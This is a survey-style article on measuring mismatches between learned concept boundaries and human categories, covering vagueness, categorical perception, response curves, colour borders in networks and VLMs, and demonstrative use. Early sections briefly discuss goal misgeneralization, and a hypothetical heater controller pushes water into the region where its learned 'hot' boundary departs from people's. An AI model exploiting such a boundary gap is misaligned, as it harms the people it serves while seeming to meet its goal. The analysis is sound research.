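# Measuring the Mismatch Between Learned Concept Boundaries and Human Categories in Continuous Domains

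## Categories on a continuous scale and how two boundaries are compared

Many everyday words divide a quantity that varies by degree. For example, people call water "warm" up to some temperature and "hot" above it. A continuous domain is a range of cases that differ by degree along one or more measurable dimensions. A category boundary is the place in that domain where a person or a system stops applying a category. A classifier trained on labelled examples of hot and cold water must also classify the temperatures in between, and nothing in its training guarantees that its boundary will match people's.

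Such differences matter for AI safety because people state goals in these words. Developers train many agents with a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour and so defines what it is trained to achieve. A reward for keeping bath water "hot" depends on a threshold temperature, even if nobody chose that temperature carefully. Sometimes a learned system assigns the reward, such as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The boundary in the reward is then the model's boundary. A boundary that fits the human one on every training case can still differ from it elsewhere. This is one route to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

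Researchers have compared human and machine boundaries, or gathered material for a comparison, for hues, the choice between "this" and "that", danger on the road, success in robot tasks, and goals in games. Human boundaries are seldom sharp lines, which complicates all of these comparisons.

### Why human boundaries are graded

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, defines a vague concept as one that picks out a category with no clearly defined boundary. "Tall" is a standard example, since there is arguably no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Nouns can be vague too. The philosopher Max Black imagined a museum with perhaps thousands of exhibits in a line, each barely different from its neighbour, with a Chippendale chair at one end and a small lump of wood at the other. A visitor walking along the line has great difficulty saying where the chairs stop.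 Ungerer and Schmid (2006), in *Prototypes and categories*, distinguish this from the blurriness of fog or a knee, which have no clear edges as objects. Each exhibit in Black's museum has clear edges, but the category "chair" has no clear boundary.

In 1973, the linguist William Labov measured how consistently a group of speakers applies a word to a borderline object, instead of asking whether the word really applies. If half of the speakers call a drawing a cup, the consistency is 50%. As Ungerer and Schmid describe the experiment, Labov showed people line drawings of cup-like vessels, one at a time, and asked them to name each one. In one series, the vessel became wider step by step while its height stayed the same. In another, it became deeper while its width stayed the same. Other drawings varied the shape (cylinders, truncated cones) and the handles, and later versions of the test added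 different materials, such as china and glass.

Without a scene to imagine, everyone called the first vessel in the widening series a cup, and most people still did so for the second. The share dropped steeply for the fourth and fifth vessels, while "bowl" slowly became more common. Labov then asked people to name the same shapes while imagining someone drinking coffee, the vessel full of mashed potatoes on a dinner table, or the vessel holding cut flowers on a shelf. The names changed with the scene. With mashed potatoes, half of the participants called the third vessel a bowl, and the change was even larger for the fourth. In the coffee scene, participants used "cup" further along the series.

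The human boundary between cups and bowls therefore depends on context, so a model can't be judged against a single boundary. A model that fits the neutral drawings perfectly would be wrong at the dinner table. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) connects this flexibility with exemplar theories of categorization, in which a person classifies a new thing by its similarity to remembered examples and needs no fixed rule.

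Context can move a boundary much further than it did in Labov's potato example. *'Please say what this word is'* (2022), a replication of a 1950s experiment by Peter Ladefoged and Donald Broadbent, describes the original result. After a neutral introductory sentence, 53 of 60 listeners heard a test word as "bit". When the same word followed a sentence with a lower first formant (the lowest resonance of the voice), only 4 of 60 heard "bit", and nearly all the others heard "bet".

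A consistency of 50% in Labov's data may mean that every speaker hesitates, or that half of them firmly say "cup" and the other half firmly say "bowl". Asking each person many times can separate these cases. Singh, Taliaferro and colleagues did this in *Blending Boundaries* (2025), using computer-made images of household objects that change from one thing into another in seven steps. Each participant saw each image eight times and picked one of two names, and the researchers put the boundary at the step where both names were equally likely. In some series, the two objects differ in a feature that is either present or absent, such as the spout that a teapot has and a mug lacks. In others, they differ in degree, as when a plate deepens into a bowl. People placed the boundary much less consistently when the difference was one of degree.

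In those series the 24 English speakers and the 21 Mandarin speakers also placed the boundary differently, while they agreed about teapots and mugs. The difference was to be expected, because the researchers had used a preliminary naming study to sort the series by whether the two languages' boundaries differed. It was also small, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.18 on a seven-step scale. Perhaps more interestingly, the bilingual participants used nearly the same boundary in both languages, close to that of the Mandarin speakers. Hampton relates graded membership to how people construct and maintain boundaries socially, through language use. Boundaries that depend on whom a speaker has talked with fit that view.

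### Categorical perception

Although the names shade into each other, people perceive the cases near a boundary as more different than they are. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) reviews the effect of the same name, in which people tell two things apart more reliably when they belong to different categories than to the same one, even if the physical difference is equal. This is why a rainbow seems to have bands although the wavelength changes smoothly across it.

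In the classic demonstration, Alvin Liberman and colleagues made a series of syllables that changed in equal acoustic steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". Listeners' names for the sounds changed quickly around the fourth value and again around the ninth and tenth. The listeners then heard sounds in threes, A, B and X, and said whether X was identical to A or to B. They were most accurate when A and B lay on either side of a naming boundary, though the steps were equal everywhere.

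In its strongest version the theory holds that listeners keep nothing of a sound except its category. Let p₁ be the probability that a listener puts the first sound in category A, and p₂ the same for the second sound, with only two categories to choose from. A listener who compares names alone, and guesses when the names of the two sounds are the same, answers correctly with probability

P(correct) = (1 + (p₁ − p₂)²) / 2

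For two sounds across the boundary, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the formula gives 82%. For two sounds inside a category, with 0.95 and 0.90, it gives barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that listeners rarely fit the formula. They discriminate better than their naming predicts, so they retain some finer information about the sound, although they rely more on the name the longer they have to remember the sound. A sharp switch in naming therefore does not mean that people cannot hear differences between sounds on the same side of the boundary.

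Training can produce such effects where there were none, though it is less clear which direction the distortion takes. In an experiment by Robert Goldstone, people learned to sort squares that came in four sizes and four levels of brightness. Afterwards, those who had sorted by brightness compared brightness more accurately than others did, especially between the two levels on either side of the learned boundary. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, found a different pattern. When stimuli varied in two dimensions, members of the same category came to look more alike, but members of different categories did not come to look more different. There was no effect when the stimuli varied in only one dimension.

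Artificial networks show this effect too. Livingston and colleagues describe simple three-layer networks that Harnad and others trained, first to reproduce lines of various lengths and then also to sort them into short and long. After the sorting task, the internal representations of lines in the same category were closer together, and those of lines in different categories were further apart. The boundary under study may therefore have distorted both a person's sense of similarity and the distances between cases inside a network, so comparing people with machines requires an independently measurable dimension, such as width or temperature.

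### Response curve, threshold and slope

Given such a dimension, one can ask people and the model about cases at many values of it and plot the share of "yes" answers at each value. The plot is a response curve; Labov's consistency profiles are an early example. The threshold is the value at which the curve crosses one half, and the slope is how sharply the curve rises there. A common way to summarize the curve is the logistic function:

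P(yes | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − t)/s))

Here x is the measured value, t is the threshold, and s sets the width of the zone of mixed answers, in the same units as x. At x = t the formula gives one half and the curve has slope 1/(4s), so a small s means a steep curve. With t = 42°C and s = 0.5°C, for example, the share of people who say "hot" rises from about 12% at 41°C to about 88% at 43°C. With a very large s the curve is nearly flat, so the dimension hardly affects the answer. For a category that people stop applying as x grows, such as "cup" for a widening vessel, the same formula describes the share who say "not a cup".

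To estimate t and s, one collects answers at several values of x and picks the pair that makes those answers most probable. The formula assumes that everyone says "no" at one extreme and "yes" at the other. If a few participants sometimes press the wrong key, the real curve levels off at perhaps 97%, and a fit that ignores this will make the slope look gentler than it is.

A curve pooled across people can be smooth even if each person has a perfectly sharp boundary, because those boundaries may lie at different temperatures. The slope then reflects disagreement among people rather than hesitation in any of them. Many classifiers always give the same answer for the same input, so their response curve along a single series of cases can be a plain step. That step is more abrupt than the pooled curve, but it may be no more abrupt than any one person's curve. It is fairer to compare the model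 with individual curves, or to compare the pooled curve with the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it outputs an answer.

### Four measures of mismatch

The simplest measure is the threshold shift, the model's t minus the people's t. It is in the units of the dimension (degrees, metres, seconds) and does not depend on how common each case is. A second measure compares the slopes, for instance as the ratio of the two values of s. Two curves can cross one half at the same point but differ in slope if the model is certain about cases on which people disagree. Young children may also draw sharper boundaries than adults do. Andersen (1975), in *Cups and glasses*, worked from the hypothesis that children first draw a discrete boundary around "cup", based on one or two perceptual features, and learn only later that the adult boundary is vague.

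Thresholds and slopes describe the curves, but measuring how often the model and the human reference disagree requires the disagreement region, which is the set of cases they classify differently. The human reference is the body of human judgments used as the standard, including the disagreement among people, though this comparison usually uses the majority answer. The rate of disagreement is the share of test cases that fall in the region. If both boundaries are sharp, the region is the stretch between the two thresholds.

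A majority answer hides whether the majority was 51% or 99%. The Jensen-Shannon distance keeps that information by comparing whole distributions of answers. Let P be the distribution of people's answers to a case, Q the distribution of the model's answers, and M the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) )

where i runs over the possible answers and a term with probability zero counts as zero. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Take a model that always says "hot". On a case where 95% of people say "hot" too, the distance is about 0.16. Where people split evenly it is 0.56, and where only 5% of them say "hot" it is 0.92. A count of matches with the majority would score the first case as right and the last as wrong, and it could do nothing sensible with the even split. The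 distance has the opposite weakness: it gives no direction, so an average of 0.3 over many cases does not reveal whether the model switches too early or too late.

### The same mismatch at 2% and at 43%

Suppose that people switch sharply from "not hot" to "hot" at 42°C and a model does so at 45°C. The threshold shift is 3°C, and the disagreement region is the range between 42 and 45°C.

Suppose someone tests the model on an ordinary collection of cases, mostly cold drinking water and boiling kettles, in which only 2% fall between 42 and 45°C, where the model and people disagree. The model agrees with people on 98% of the cases, which would satisfy most developers. If the cases are instead spread evenly from 40 to 47°C, the disagreement region covers three of the seven degrees, so the model disagrees with people on 3/7 of the cases, or 43%. An even spread from 30 to 60°C would give 10% disagreement,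 and a test using only water at 43 and 44°C would give 100%.

The model is the same in these tests, so a mismatch rate cannot be interpreted without knowing how the test cases are distributed. Two published rates are comparable only if their test cases are equally dense around the boundary. The threshold shift does not have this problem, but measuring it requires test cases close to the boundary, and ordinary data sets may contain very few of them.

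A system's own behavior can also change the distribution. For example, a heater's controller might keep bath water as warm as possible without making it "hot", using the model above to decide what counts as "hot". The controller would hold the water just below 45°C, so nearly all the water it delivers would lie in the disagreement region, even though the model scored 98% on its ordinary test.

### Threshold, insensitivity, wrong dimension or misreading

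The same wrong answer can have different causes, which need different repairs. Suppose the model is given a picture of a 43°C bath with a thermometer in it and answers "not hot".

The model may have a shifted threshold, meaning that it goes by temperature, as people do, but switches categories at a higher value. One can check this by changing only the temperature in the picture. If so, the model's response curve should rise as steeply as the human one, but at higher temperatures.

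If the curve stays flat from 30 to 60°C, the model is insensitive to temperature. Its answer of "not hot" at 43°C then did not depend on the temperature, and moving a threshold will not help because the model does not have one.

The model may also use the wrong dimension, relying on a feature that was only correlated with the human category in training. Steam is a plausible candidate, since pictures of hot water often show it. This error is easy to miss in ordinary pictures because the steam increases with the temperature, so the curve plotted against temperature looks normal. Detecting it requires varying the two features separately, by adding steam to a picture of a cool bath and removing it from a picture of a scalding one. If the answers change with the steam, the dimension is wrong. Changing only the temperature is not enough, because the curve would be flat both for a model that relies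 on steam and for one that relies on no particular feature.

A harmless version of the same thing occurs between human languages. Singh and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Kronenfeld, Armstrong and Wilmoth of the names for drinking vessels. English speakers went by material when they called something a "glass", so they called paper and plastic vessels "cups". Hebrew speakers went by shape and used the same word, "cos", for glass vessels and for paper and Styrofoam cups. The two rules give the same result for ordinary glass tumblers but different results for paper cups. The English, Hebrew and Japanese speakers in the study judged the similarity of the vessels almost identically, even though they sorted them by different features.

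That last observation rules out a perception error, in which the system answers wrongly because it misread the case, not because it applies the category differently. The bath model would make such an error if it took the thermometer to show 40°C. If it misread every thermometer by the same three degrees, its response curve would be identical to that of a model with a shifted threshold, and varying the temperature would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, one can ask the model for the reading or give it the true temperature in words. If the mistake disappears once the model has the right number, the error lay in perception. Both checks can mislead, because a model may report a value it didn't use in its answer, and it may apply one boundary to numbers in a text and another to pictures.

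Ilievski and colleagues hold that, for people and AI to work together effectively, a learned model's output must agree with human concepts, but the process behind it need not. This seems right for a shifted threshold or a misread thermometer, because how the model reached its output makes no difference to the person in the bath. If the model relies on the wrong dimension, such as steam instead of temperature, the view holds only if "output" includes the model's output on cool water with steam and scalding water without it. Agreement on the available cases is weak evidence of agreement on these unusual ones, and examining the process is one way to find out which unusual cases to test.

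### How far people agree with one another

When people disagree about a case, a model that gives one answer cannot match all of them. If 60% of people call a case "hot" and 40% do not, the best possible answer matches 60% of them. The model's average agreement with individual human answers therefore cannot exceed the average size of the majority across the test set. For example, if the majority is 95% on four fifths of the cases and 60% on the rest, the limit is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. A model that reaches 88% cannot improve its single answers by learning more from these labels, but it could still learn to predict how people split on each case.

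Reproducing the split takes many more judgments than labelling usually collects. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, gathered 511,400 decisions from 2,570 people about 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, or roughly 50 decisions for each photograph. People mostly agreed on most of the images, but for a minority their answers divided, most often between cats and dogs, horses and deer, or cars and trucks. Even with 50 answers, an observed even split has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Part of the division also came from the low resolution of the photographs, which Battleday and colleagues compare to removing information. People who cannot make out an animal disagree for a different reason from people who see it clearly but differ over what to call it. A sharper picture would lead the first group to agree,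 and a model that had one could reasonably be more certain than they were.

People agree more on some categories than on others. They differ far more over when a driver needs a warning, for example, than over what counts as a teapot, so a shift in a model's threshold has to be judged against the spread of human thresholds. If nearly everyone switches to "hot" between 41 and 43°C, a model that switches at 45°C is plainly off. If people's thresholds run from 38 to 47°C, the same model is within the human range, and anyone who wants to correct it first has to decide whose threshold it should follow.

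## Colour: the borders an image classifier draws across the hue circle

Hue is a convenient continuous domain for comparing people with machines because it has a single dimension, which a computer can set exactly. It runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. In 2022, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues looked for hue category boundaries in a network that nobody had taught colour names (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*). The network only classifies pictures, so the experiment is about a learned concept rather than a goal.

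The network was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer design from 2016 that is very small by today's standards. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes by the object shown.

### Testing an object classifier on hue

An object classifier outputs only object classes, so researchers cannot ask it directly about colour. They have a similar problem with animals. In 1971, Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colours to one of three samples, then showed them new colours and noted where along the spectrum the birds switched from one sample to another. The birds switched at similar places even when the training colours were different, which suggests that the switches depended on the birds' own colour categories.

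De Vries and colleagues did much the same with the network. They replaced its output layer with a new one with random weights and between four and nine outputs. They kept the other weights fixed, so training could change only how the new layer used the features the network had learned from objects. Each training picture showed the word "color" somewhere on a grey background, in a hue from one of several narrow bands spaced evenly around the circle. The new layer learned to tell the bands apart. Together the bands covered a fifth of the circle, so with six bands, each was 12° wide, with gaps of 48° between them.

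The researchers then tested the new layer at 100 steps around the hue circle, using 60 pictures at each step. They placed a border wherever the most common answer changed from one step to the next. Then they shifted all the bands slightly and trained a new output layer, repeating this until they had covered 150 positions for each number of bands, or 900 output layers in total.

The bands must be shifted because any classifier with several outputs will divide the hue circle somewhere, so a single test always produces borders. Suppose two neighbouring bands are centred on 0° and 60°. If the fixed layers represent hue as a smooth scale, the border will fall near the midpoint, at 30°. If both bands then move by 20°, the border should move to about 50°. But if the fixed layers represent all hues up to 40° as similar and those just beyond as different, the border will stay near 40° in both tests.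 In a plot with one row for each position of the bands, borders imposed by the test form diagonal lines, and borders that belong to the network form vertical ones.

### Seven borders

Most of the lines were close to vertical. The researchers counted how often a border fell at each hue across all 900 output layers and found seven peaks. The resulting categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in green.

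To measure how stable the borders were, the researchers compared the rows of the plot in pairs and found how far one row had to be shifted to best match the other. Fixed borders require only small shifts, while borders that move with the bands require shifts of all sizes. For comparison, the researchers simulated borders that moved exactly with the bands and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the seven colour categories. The distribution of shifts for the object-trained network overlapped 74% with that for the colour-trained network and 48% with that for the simulated moving borders. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two comparison distributions overlap each other. The object-trained network differed significantly from both, so its representation of hue is only partly categorical.

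The 74% measures only how stable the borders are, not how well they agree with human colour categories.

The pattern was fairly consistent across other networks. ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers gave nearly the same borders, though occasionally there was an extra border near green or magenta, or the one between red and orange was missing. Four of five other architectures, all but VGG19, also divided the hues in order. Brightness was a possible confound, since fully saturated yellow is much lighter than fully saturated blue. Adding grey words and varying the brightness of the background moved some borders slightly but didn't change the overall pattern.

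The researchers also located the borders by a second method, based on categorical perception, the tendency to see members of one category as more alike than members of different categories. If a set of borders fits the network, a new output layer should quickly learn to put two hues from the same region into one class. An evolutionary search began with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, the researchers briefly trained an output layer on hues from just inside both ends of every region, and used the layer's accuracy as the set's score. The ten best sets went into the next round unchanged, and recombinations of good sets made up the other 90. After 40 rounds, the best sets had nearly converged. Twelve such searches put the borders close to the original ones, except between green and turquoise. These results support the positions of the borders but not their number, which the researchers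 had fixed at seven.

### Ten people with the same task

Ten human observers, including two of the study's authors, did a matching task on an iPad. A coloured ring appeared in the centre with seven coloured discs around it, and the observer tapped the disc most similar to the ring. The seven hues shifted around the hue circle from trial to trial, as the bands had done for the network. Each person completed 1,225 trials, covering 35 ring colours at 35 positions of the discs.

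People's borders also stayed largely in place. As in the network, the categories were narrow from red to yellow and widest in green, and the average colour of each category looked much the same. De Vries and colleagues describe the agreement as large, but they judge it by comparing plots side by side, which doesn't give a threshold shift in degrees for each border.

The border between green and turquoise is the least well supported. The network's border count had no sharp peak there, and the evolutionary search put the border in a different place. An earlier study by Hansen and Gegenfurtner found that people also vary most at this border. Since neither the network nor people have a firm border there, a difference between their thresholds would mean little.

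### The same pictures with a different task

Some of the network's borders may reflect which colours are common in photographs. The researchers took the strongly coloured pixels from about 535,000 ImageNet pictures and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide their hues into seven groups. Many of the borders between these groups lay near the network's, but some did not.

In the most informative control, the researchers kept the architecture and pictures the same and changed only the task. They trained another ResNet-18 on ImageNet pictures to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, then repeated the border test. A few borders stayed in place, but the network did not divide the hues in order around the circle, and its categories looked little like human ones. The difference therefore most likely came from the task, though the study shows this result for only one scene network.

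These results bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that many different learners will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. A network without any colour words came close to human colour borders, which supports the conjecture. But a second network trained on the same pictures did not come close, so learning from the same world was not enough, and the task also had to make the colour distinctions useful.

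Human colour categories could have entered the object network through its labels. People decided which objects in ImageNet count as different kinds, perhaps partly by colour. For example, a border between orange and yellow helps a network tell oranges from lemons. The scene control cannot exclude this influence, because its labels also came from people. De Vries and colleagues propose training networks on image collections from different cultures to see whether the borders follow the local colour categories.

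### Is object recognition special?

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) addressed the same question with a different test. The frozen network received four pictures of shapes in the colours of Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. Two shapes were in the colour being tested, and the other two were in typical colours from two categories, such as red and orange. A simple classifier on top of the network, trained beforehand to pick the odd one out, chose one picture. If it chose the red shape, the test colour counted as orange. Repeating this for all pairs of eight colour terms gave each chip a category, which Akbarinia compared with human data for 209 chips.

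The better of two ImageNet networks matched the human category for up to 76% of the chips. CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, reached 89% with its vision part alone and 95% when used to choose between phrases such as "This is a red shape". The 76% is only eight points above the score of a simple rule that assigns each chip to the nearest typical colour, measured in raw red, green and blue values. An ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 68%, the same as the rule. The networks were more confident than the rule, whose accuracy fell to a third when only clear-cut classifications counted, while theirs hardly changed.

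Akbarinia also tested 24 networks with the same design, each trained for a different task on the same four million pictures, mostly of indoor scenes. Their best agreement with people ranged from 16% to 82%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Networks for semantic tasks such as object classification did best, and those for two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise did worst. A network trained to find edges in three dimensions had human-like categories, but one trained to find edges in the flat image did not.

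This confirms that the task matters, but it weakens the case for a special link to objects, because scene classification also produced human-like categories. The two results may be compatible, since a network might make the single distinction between natural and man-made scenes almost entirely from shape and texture, but could rely more on colour to sort scenes into many kinds. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

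Networks that put a chip in different categories often differed less than the categories suggest. The test gives each colour term a graded score before choosing one, and for most tasks these scores were moderately correlated between networks (about 0.65). Two networks can therefore give a colour different names because the top terms had nearly equal scores and a small difference changed which one ranked first.

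Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, offer some evidence that the human labels are unnecessary. They compared eleven vision networks with a model of human colour naming. The model, built from a survey of 2,496 people, gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of pictures and need no labels, came closest to it. The similarities between colours inside these networks correlated at 0.67 with the human model, against 0.58 for the best of the other networks. Controlling for ordinary colour distance widened the gap to 0.47 against 0.28.

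This seems to conflict with Akbarinia's finding that a network trained to reproduce its input had no human-like categories, though the designs and measures differ. When Igali and Shamoi scored their networks on category borders instead of graded similarity, the networks were hard to tell apart. Unlabelled pictures may therefore be enough for human-like gradations of colour, but whether they are enough for human-like borders is less clear. The networks' training methods also differed in ways other than the use of labels.

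### How recent models name colours

A VLM's output layer doesn't need replacing, because the VLM can be shown a colour and asked to name it. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six small open VLMs this way on the 330 Munsell chips from a classic naming study. The VLMs agreed with people 83 to 100% of the time on the 111 chips most typical of their colours. On the full set, they agreed with two computational models of human naming only 64 to 83% of the time.

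The full set includes the typical chips, so the drop at the borders is larger than these figures show. One model, GLM-4.1V, matched people on all 111 typical chips and matched a computational model called NICE on 77.5% of the full set. *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that NICE also matches people on all 111 typical chips, so GLM-4.1V must have matched NICE on only about 66% of the other 219. People also agree less about the names of those chips, so some of the mismatch comes from uncertainty in the human names.

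In a larger test with 957 colours, Gomez-Villa and colleagues collected 100 answers per colour from each model. In every model, "green" covered the widest range of hues, while "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ranges. In *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories*, Kadyrgali, Toganas and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in people, with a narrow, sharply bordered yellow and a broad green with longer transitions. The ResNet-18 also had a broad green. Some of that breadth comes from the computer hue scale, on which equal steps do not look equally large, but the scale cannot explain why the models match people in this respect.

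A model may misname a colour without misperceiving it. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports more than 68,000 trials in which Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model had to tell colours apart. A formula designed to match human vision predicted their successes and failures better than any distance between pixel values. If this holds for other VLMs, many of their naming mismatches come from how they categorise colours rather than how they perceive them.

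*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) is based on a board game in which players pick the square on a colour chart that best fits a word. The models often found the right broad category but missed the shade people agreed on. Some picked the same blue square for "apple", "toad" and "axolotl", an error that moving the borders between colours would not fix.

### Colour borders across languages

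Human colour borders also differ between languages, which makes "the human border" ambiguous. Mylonas and colleagues asked speakers to name colours in their own words, then found the smallest vocabulary in each language that covers all colours. This vocabulary has 47 names in American English, 32 each in British English and Greek, 27 in French and 7 in Himba, which is spoken in Namibia. The Himba word "burou" covers nine American English categories, from navy blue to turquoise, and "serandu" covers both red and pink.

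Models do not reproduce these vocabularies. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found 21 colour terms that all their models used in English and 22 in Chinese, but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. They attribute the difference to uneven training data. The count is strict, since one model with poor French can remove a word from the shared list, but French speakers clearly use more than seven colour words.

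Mylonas and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, translate colour words and then give red, green and blue values for its translations. They found that the model often gave the wrong colour for a word it had translated correctly. It consistently failed to translate from Himba.

Language models can represent colour similarly across languages without closely matching human vision. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared the similarities between six models' internal representations of colour descriptions with distances in CIELAB, a colour space built so that distance approximates visible difference. On a measure that is 1 for identical patterns, the match with CIELAB was between 0 and 0.2, while the match between languages ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. Agreement among learners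 is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people, because the learners may share something else, such as the way people write about colour.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, propose a different reason for convergence. In their account, a good colour vocabulary minimizes

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

Here U is the actual colour, M is the speaker's noisy impression of it, and W is the word. Complexity, I(M;W), measures how much detail the vocabulary carries. Accuracy, I(W;U), measures how much a word reveals about the colour. β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. Human languages come close to the optimum for some value of β.

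To see whether models share this bias, Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, both since superseded, a few of 330 colours labelled with invented words and had them name the whole set. A sample of each round's answers became the labelled examples for the next. Over the rounds, random vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of real languages. The invented words prevented direct copying, but both models had been trained on a great deal of human text about colour, so they may have picked up the bias from people. When the models named colours in English, Gemini's alignment with English speakers was 0.69 for pictures and Llama's was 0.55 for numerical colour values, which leaves considerable mismatch.

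Language may mostly strengthen borders that vision already supplies. *Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026) compared 21 networks, some trained only on images and some on images and text. Language made the networks agree sooner and amplified faint distinctions, but it added no new ones. This fits Akbarinia's result that CLIP's image encoder alone nearly matches the full model.

### Convex concept regions

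The border test on the hue circle is easiest to interpret when each category is one unbroken stretch of hue. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made a more general claim about natural human concepts, partly on the evidence of how people divide colour space. He represents things as points in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity, and holds that natural concepts occupy convex regions. In the formal version given by *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), a region C is convex if, for any two points x and y in C and any λ between 0 and 1,

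λx + (1 − λ)y is also in C.

A concept forms a convex region if anything that lies between two examples of it is also an example. Such regions make it easy to generalize from a few cases. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) examines whether concepts form convex regions inside networks too.

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, led by Lars Kai Hansen, published measurements of convexity in 2025 (summarized in the university's news by Jensen, 2025). Lenka Tetkova and colleagues used two definitions. Euclidean convexity is the definition given above, with straight lines through the network's internal space. Graph convexity allows for curved spaces. The researchers link similar data points into a network of neighbours, and a concept is convex if the shortest path between any two of its members stays among its members.

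The researchers found that convexity was common in models of images, text, sound, human movement and medical data. Convexity increased when they fine-tuned a model for a classification task. A concept's convexity after pretraining predicted how well the model would do on the task after fine-tuning.

However, a convex concept can still differ from the human one, because convexity describes a concept's shape and not its position. In the bath-water example, people and the model both had convex regions for "hot", but with different thresholds. Convexity does make a known region easier to check, because any case between two members is also a member. But "between" refers to the network's internal space, and the cases between two others in that space may not be the ones a person would place between them.

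## Nearness: where people and models switch from "this" to "that"

People choose between "this tomato" and "that tomato" largely by how far away the tomato is, whereas they call it red wherever they stand. Linguists call words like "this" and "that" demonstratives. English and Chinese have two, while Japanese and Korean have three. Demonstratives are useful for comparing boundaries because a researcher can set the distance exactly, and people choose the word without stopping to think about where "near" ends.

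### The memory game

In 2023, Kenny Coventry and colleagues recorded which demonstratives 874 speakers of 29 languages used. Their procedure was the memory game, in which participants mistakenly believe the experiment is about how language affects memory. Each participant sits at a long table, points at a disk on the table with a coloured shape on it, and names the shape in three words, such as "that black cross". In this study the disk lay 25 to 50 cm, 150 to 175 cm or 275 to 300 cm away.

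Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, gave a version of the game to four VLMs. The models only describe pictures, so this again tests a concept, not a goal. The researchers rendered a disk on a bare desk at 0.25, 1.50 and 2.75 m from the viewpoint, with five shapes in four colours, for 20 images at each distance. The prompt asked for the same three words in English, Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

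The researchers rescaled the probabilities that the model assigned to the demonstratives so that they added up to one. They then compared these probabilities with the choices of Coventry's participants using the Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance over the three positions of the disk, with the number of usable images out of 60 in brackets.

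| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.50 (34) | – (12) | 0.61 (12) | 0.87 (18) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.63 (45) | 0.51 (28) | 0.58 (18) | 0.73 (19) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.15 (50) | 0.65 (48) | 0.66 (44) | 0.92 (38) |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.44 (49) | 0.37 (44) | 0.51 (22) | 0.74 (26) |
| Equal chance for each word | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Only two of the 15 averages beat the last row, which shows the score from giving every word the same probability regardless of the picture.

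### Flat curves

Watanabe and colleagues found that the models' choices changed less with distance than people's did. The English results show by how much. Because English has only two demonstratives, one can work back from the published distances to approximate shares, assuming that people mostly say "this" at 25 cm and "that" further away. On that assumption, people said "this" about 72% of the time at 0.25 m, 17% at 1.50 m and 9% at 2.75 m. Gemma 3 12B favoured "this" at about 97% at all three distances, and Gemma 3 4B went from about 94% to 88%. (At the nearest position a much lower share would also fit the figures, but the researchers report that the Gemma models behaved similarly at all distances.)

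Gemma 3 12B doesn't switch from "this" to "that" in the tested range, so its curve differs from the human curve in slope as well as threshold. The model might still switch at 5 or 10 m, though, since any curve looks flat far from its threshold. Images with a more distant disk would show whether it does.

In Japanese, people's most common word changed from "kono" at 0.25 m to "sono" at 1.50 m and "ano" at 2.75 m. Qwen3-VL 32B preferred "kono" at every distance, and the other three models preferred "sono". This comparison is harder to interpret than the English one because "sono" is also the word for things near the listener. Coventry's team varied the listener's position, but the scenes given to the models contained only a desk and a disk.

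The averages can also make a flat curve look good. Qwen3-VL 32B has one of the two results that beat the baseline, 0.37 in Chinese, but this is the average of distances from people of 0.82, 0.23 and 0.05 at the three test positions. At 25 cm, people chose the near word about 95% of the time, but the model gave it only about 8%. The model favoured the far word at all three positions and scored well because two of them are far away.

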